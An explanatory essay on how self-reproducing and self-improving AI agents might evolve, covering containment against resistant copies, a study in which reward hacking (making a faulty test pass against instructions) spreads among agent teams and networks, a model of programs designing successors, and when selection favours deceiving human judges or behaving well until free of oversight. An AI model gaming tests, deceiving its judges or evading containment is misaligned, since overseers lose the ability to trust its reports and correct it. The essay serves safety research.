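Stricter containment selects more strongly for resistance, as long as it doesn't become equally effective against resistant copies. Suppose each agent makes ten copies and then stops running, and defenders remove 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones. An ordinary agent leaves 0.1 surviving copies on average and a resistant agent leaves five, so resistance multiplies fitness by 50. If defenders removed only 60% of the ordinary copies and still half of the resistant ones, resistance would multiply fitness by 1.25.

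But selection can't favor resistance before resistant copies exist. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10,000 ordinary agents, and one copy in a million comes out resistant. The agents make 100,000 copies in the first round, 10,000 in the second, and so on, for a total of about 111,000 before they die out. The chance that a resistant copy arises and survives the first removal is then only about 5%. If the outbreak starts with ten million agents, they make about 111 million copies, and at least one resistant lineage is practically certain to survive.

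| Agents at the start | Share of copies that are resistant | Chance that a resistant lineage survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | one in a million | about 5% |
| 10,000 | one in 1,000 | almost certain |
| 10 million | one in a million | almost certain |

Imperfect containment can therefore work if it starts early and resistance is rare. The second row is a particular worry for AI, because an agent that understood why defenders had removed its relatives might design resistant copies far more often than random mutation would produce them.

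Boudry accepts that AI systems that reproduce on their own would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. He compares them to computer viruses, which may spread quickly at first and sometimes alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders still update their software long before every computer is infected, and after decades neither side has won permanently. He expects defenders to use well-behaved AI systems against the self-reproducing ones, which he thinks could win only if they improved too quickly for anyone to respond.

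The comparison with computer viruses is reassuring about how well defenders can adapt, but the most important difference from evolving AI is that most viruses don't produce improved variants. Hackers write the new ones, so defenders have mainly competed with human programmers and not with programs that redesign themselves. We also can't infer from the history of computer viruses whether the AI systems used for defense would keep up.

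### Five properties to measure

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can "become a lineage." They would measure five properties, which the table applies to Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Making copies or new instances without people | Programs copy themselves | A fixed program starts each new agent |
| Passing on changes | Program code | Code kept in the archive |
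| Producing variation | Copying errors and exchanged code | Agents rewrite their own code |
| Selection pressure | Speed of copying | Mainly test scores |
| Access to the outside world | None | Isolated, with limited network access |

Both systems inherit changes, produce variation and undergo selection, but neither could easily spread outside its experiment. An assistant with a permanent memory, a budget and access to rented computers might have all five properties even if its developer never intended it to evolve. Rana and Singh would require developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including changes to its instructions, memory and tools. They also propose limits on release, such as a ban on agents that rent computing power or deploy themselves without supervision.

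These properties show whether a system could evolve, but not which traits would spread. If the proposed ancestry records also included each version's traits, they could supply many of the numbers needed for a forecast.

### A habit that spreads without reproduction

Such records would miss a trait that passes between unrelated agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass anyway.

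Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could read a record of the programs their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labeled each program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

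In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheats to imitate. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing a cheat also had a large effect of its own. In a later experiment that held the instructions constant, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model.

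Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents. One agent in each network cheated in every round, and each agent could see the latest programs of six neighbors, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings.

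The odds of cheating grew by about 51% per round, although no agent left more copies than another and the models' parameters never changed. Someone who saw only the growth in cheating could mistake it for the result of a selection coefficient of 0.51. As with practices that rival firms copy, the spread is transmission if the population consists of agents, but may be selection if it consists of pieces of code. Removing the agents that cheated would therefore not stop the cheating if their code stayed in the record.

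The habit did not always last. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had started the first problem with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem cheated.

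Models also differed in how easily they picked up cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Developers can still select for models that resist bad examples, but they need to test them alongside other agents, because testing agents alone would have missed most of the cheating in the other models.

### Programs that design their successors

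Harris models only descent and leaves out imitation. Every program designs successors, which design their own successors, so the possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. Evolution only moves forward through the tree, so an exact copy of a program counts as a new point further along.

Each program m has two sets of numbers. The design probabilities, Qₙₘ, give the chance that its successor will be program n. They depend on how program m works, so people can't set them directly. The fitness, fₘ, is the amount of computing power that people give to its successors. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

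yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

For example, a program with a fitness of 2 might have a 70% chance of designing program X and a 30% chance of designing program Y. One unit of the original program then produces 1.4 units of X and 0.6 units of Y.

To follow a lineage, take the average fitness of its members in each generation, weighted by how common they are. Its size after t generations is the product of those averages:

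Z(t) = f̄(0) × f̄(1) × … × f̄(t − 1)

The lineage exponent is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows, if that limit exists. It is a geometric mean, as in the earlier example of reckless and cautious variants, but it covers all of a program's descendants and so includes the program's skill at designing them.

Suppose lineage A has a fitness of 2 in the first generation and 1 in every later one. Lineage B has a fitness of 1 in the first generation and 1.5 afterwards. Both start with one unit.

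| Generations | Size of A | Size of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 5.1 | 72% |
| 10 | 2 | 38.4 | 95% |

B is ahead by the third generation. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B takes over in the long run. Someone who measured fitness only in the first generation would estimate A's advantage at 100% and predict that A would make up 99% of the population after seven generations. A developer who kept only the leading lineage after the first round would never discover that B was better.

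A program's exponent reflects the best long-run growth that its descendants can achieve. Harris proves that this exponent can't be lower than that of any descendant. A poor design choice can permanently limit how well later generations do. In one of his examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and its two possible successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The step up or down then halves in every generation. Lineages that always step up approach a fitness of 2, but a lineage that steps down at the start can never exceed 1, even if it steps up every time after that.

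This makes prediction difficult, because the exponent depends on programs that don't exist yet. A developer can estimate it only by letting programs produce descendants and testing those. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which does something similar. Wang and colleagues, who designed it, found that an agent's test score was a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement, so the machine also takes account of how well the agent's descendants perform. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some support to this approach. Its best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. The machine would have discarded this line if it had kept only agents that improved on their parents.

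Even the scores of an AI's descendants are only partial evidence of how later generations will perform. Two lineages can perform equally well for ten generations and then diverge when one reaches a design that it can't improve.

### Why fitness need not rise

One might expect that giving more computing power to the fittest programs would at least make the average program fitter. Without mutation, it does. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, in the form that Harris derives from the Price equation, says that selection raises average fitness by

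Var(f)/f̄

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness among the programs. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 1 and half have 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so exact copying raises the average to 2.5. But if every program designs successors that are 20% less fit than itself, the new average is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2, and selection has achieved nothing. If successors are 30% less fit, average fitness falls to 1.75.

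In an extreme case, each program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Selection then has no alternative to favor, so fitness can fall to zero. This is possible because people control how much computing power each program gets, but not how good its designs are.

A partial remedy is to ensure that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. Harris shows that the population's long-run growth rate is then at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach. This guarantee is weak when η is small. For example, if η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the guaranteed minimum growth rate is 0.2, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

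The guarantee is stronger when programs can produce copies that never change. Suppose every program has a chance of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any program can reach.

For example, suppose a program has a fitness of 2. One in ten of its successors is a locked copy, and the other nine are bad designs with a fitness of 0.5, whose own successors are no better. Average fitness drops from 2 to 0.65 in the next generation. But the locked copies double in every generation while the others halve, so the average recovers to 1.46 two generations later and 1.95 two generations after that. Without the locked copies, the average would have stayed at 0.5. If a better program appears later, its own locked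 copies will outgrow these in the same way.

A developer could do much the same by storing each successful program and keeping some exact copies running. This protects against bad designs but doesn't create good ones, so the highest reachable fitness still depends on what the programs can invent. The proof also needs the upper limit on fitness. Without it, a new program may reproduce so fast that its offspring outnumber all the locked copies made so far. In an example from Harris, this happens in every generation, and most of the offspring are useless each time.

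### When does selection favor deception?

The fitness that rises in Harris's model is whatever earns computing power, which may not be what people need. He considers a case where fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the people who judge the programs:

f = f_u + f_d

If programs can make locked copies, and some can come close to the maximum of both parts at once, then both parts rise to their maximum. The population becomes as useful as possible and as deceptive as the judges reward it for being.

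The result can change if a program can't have both, for example because it has to divide a fixed amount of effort between real work and deception. If spending all its effort on work would earn 1 and spending it all on deception would earn 0.5, the fittest program is completely honest. If deception would earn 2, the fittest program does no useful work. Selection for deception therefore depends on how easily programs can fool the judges and how much useful work they have to give up to do it. Developers could estimate both by measuring how much computing power judges give to programs that exaggerate their results.

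Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective tests instead of human judgment, so that programs could no longer get more of it by fooling people. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Vaid's agents did this when an automatic check accepted code that broke the rules. Objective tests would therefore remove one reason for deception to evolve, but they would not make the most successful programs honest.

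High average fitness also doesn't prevent rare disasters. Suppose 99.9999% of programs are close to the maximum and behave well. If ten million programs are running, about ten are exceptions. Where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, high average fitness is little evidence of safety. For the same reason, Harris's result about expected usefulness requires a limit on the harm a bad program can do.

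### What the model leaves out

Harris notes that programs in his model don't communicate, form alliances or respond to one another's behavior, and that they can't merge or borrow parts of each other's code. So a cheat can't spread between unrelated programs the way it did in Vaid's networks, and an agent can't pick up useful code the way bacteria pick up resistance genes. Either kind of transfer would let a trait survive after the lineage in which it arose had died out.

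The model also leaves out drift, because it tracks average amounts rather than individual programs. Drift matters little in a population of millions but a great deal when a developer can run only four programs. Suppose two of the four belong to lineage A and two to lineage B, and the developer fills four new places at random, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Lineage B then has a 20% chance of disappearing in the first generation, despite its higher exponent.

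Finally, each program's fitness in Harris's model stays the same whatever people learn about the program. In practice, developers who found that a lineage had been deceiving them could cut off its computing power in the next round. A program that foresaw this might behave well until it no longer depended on them for that power. The model includes neither response, so a forecast of deception would also have to account for how quickly people detect it and how well programs anticipate detection.
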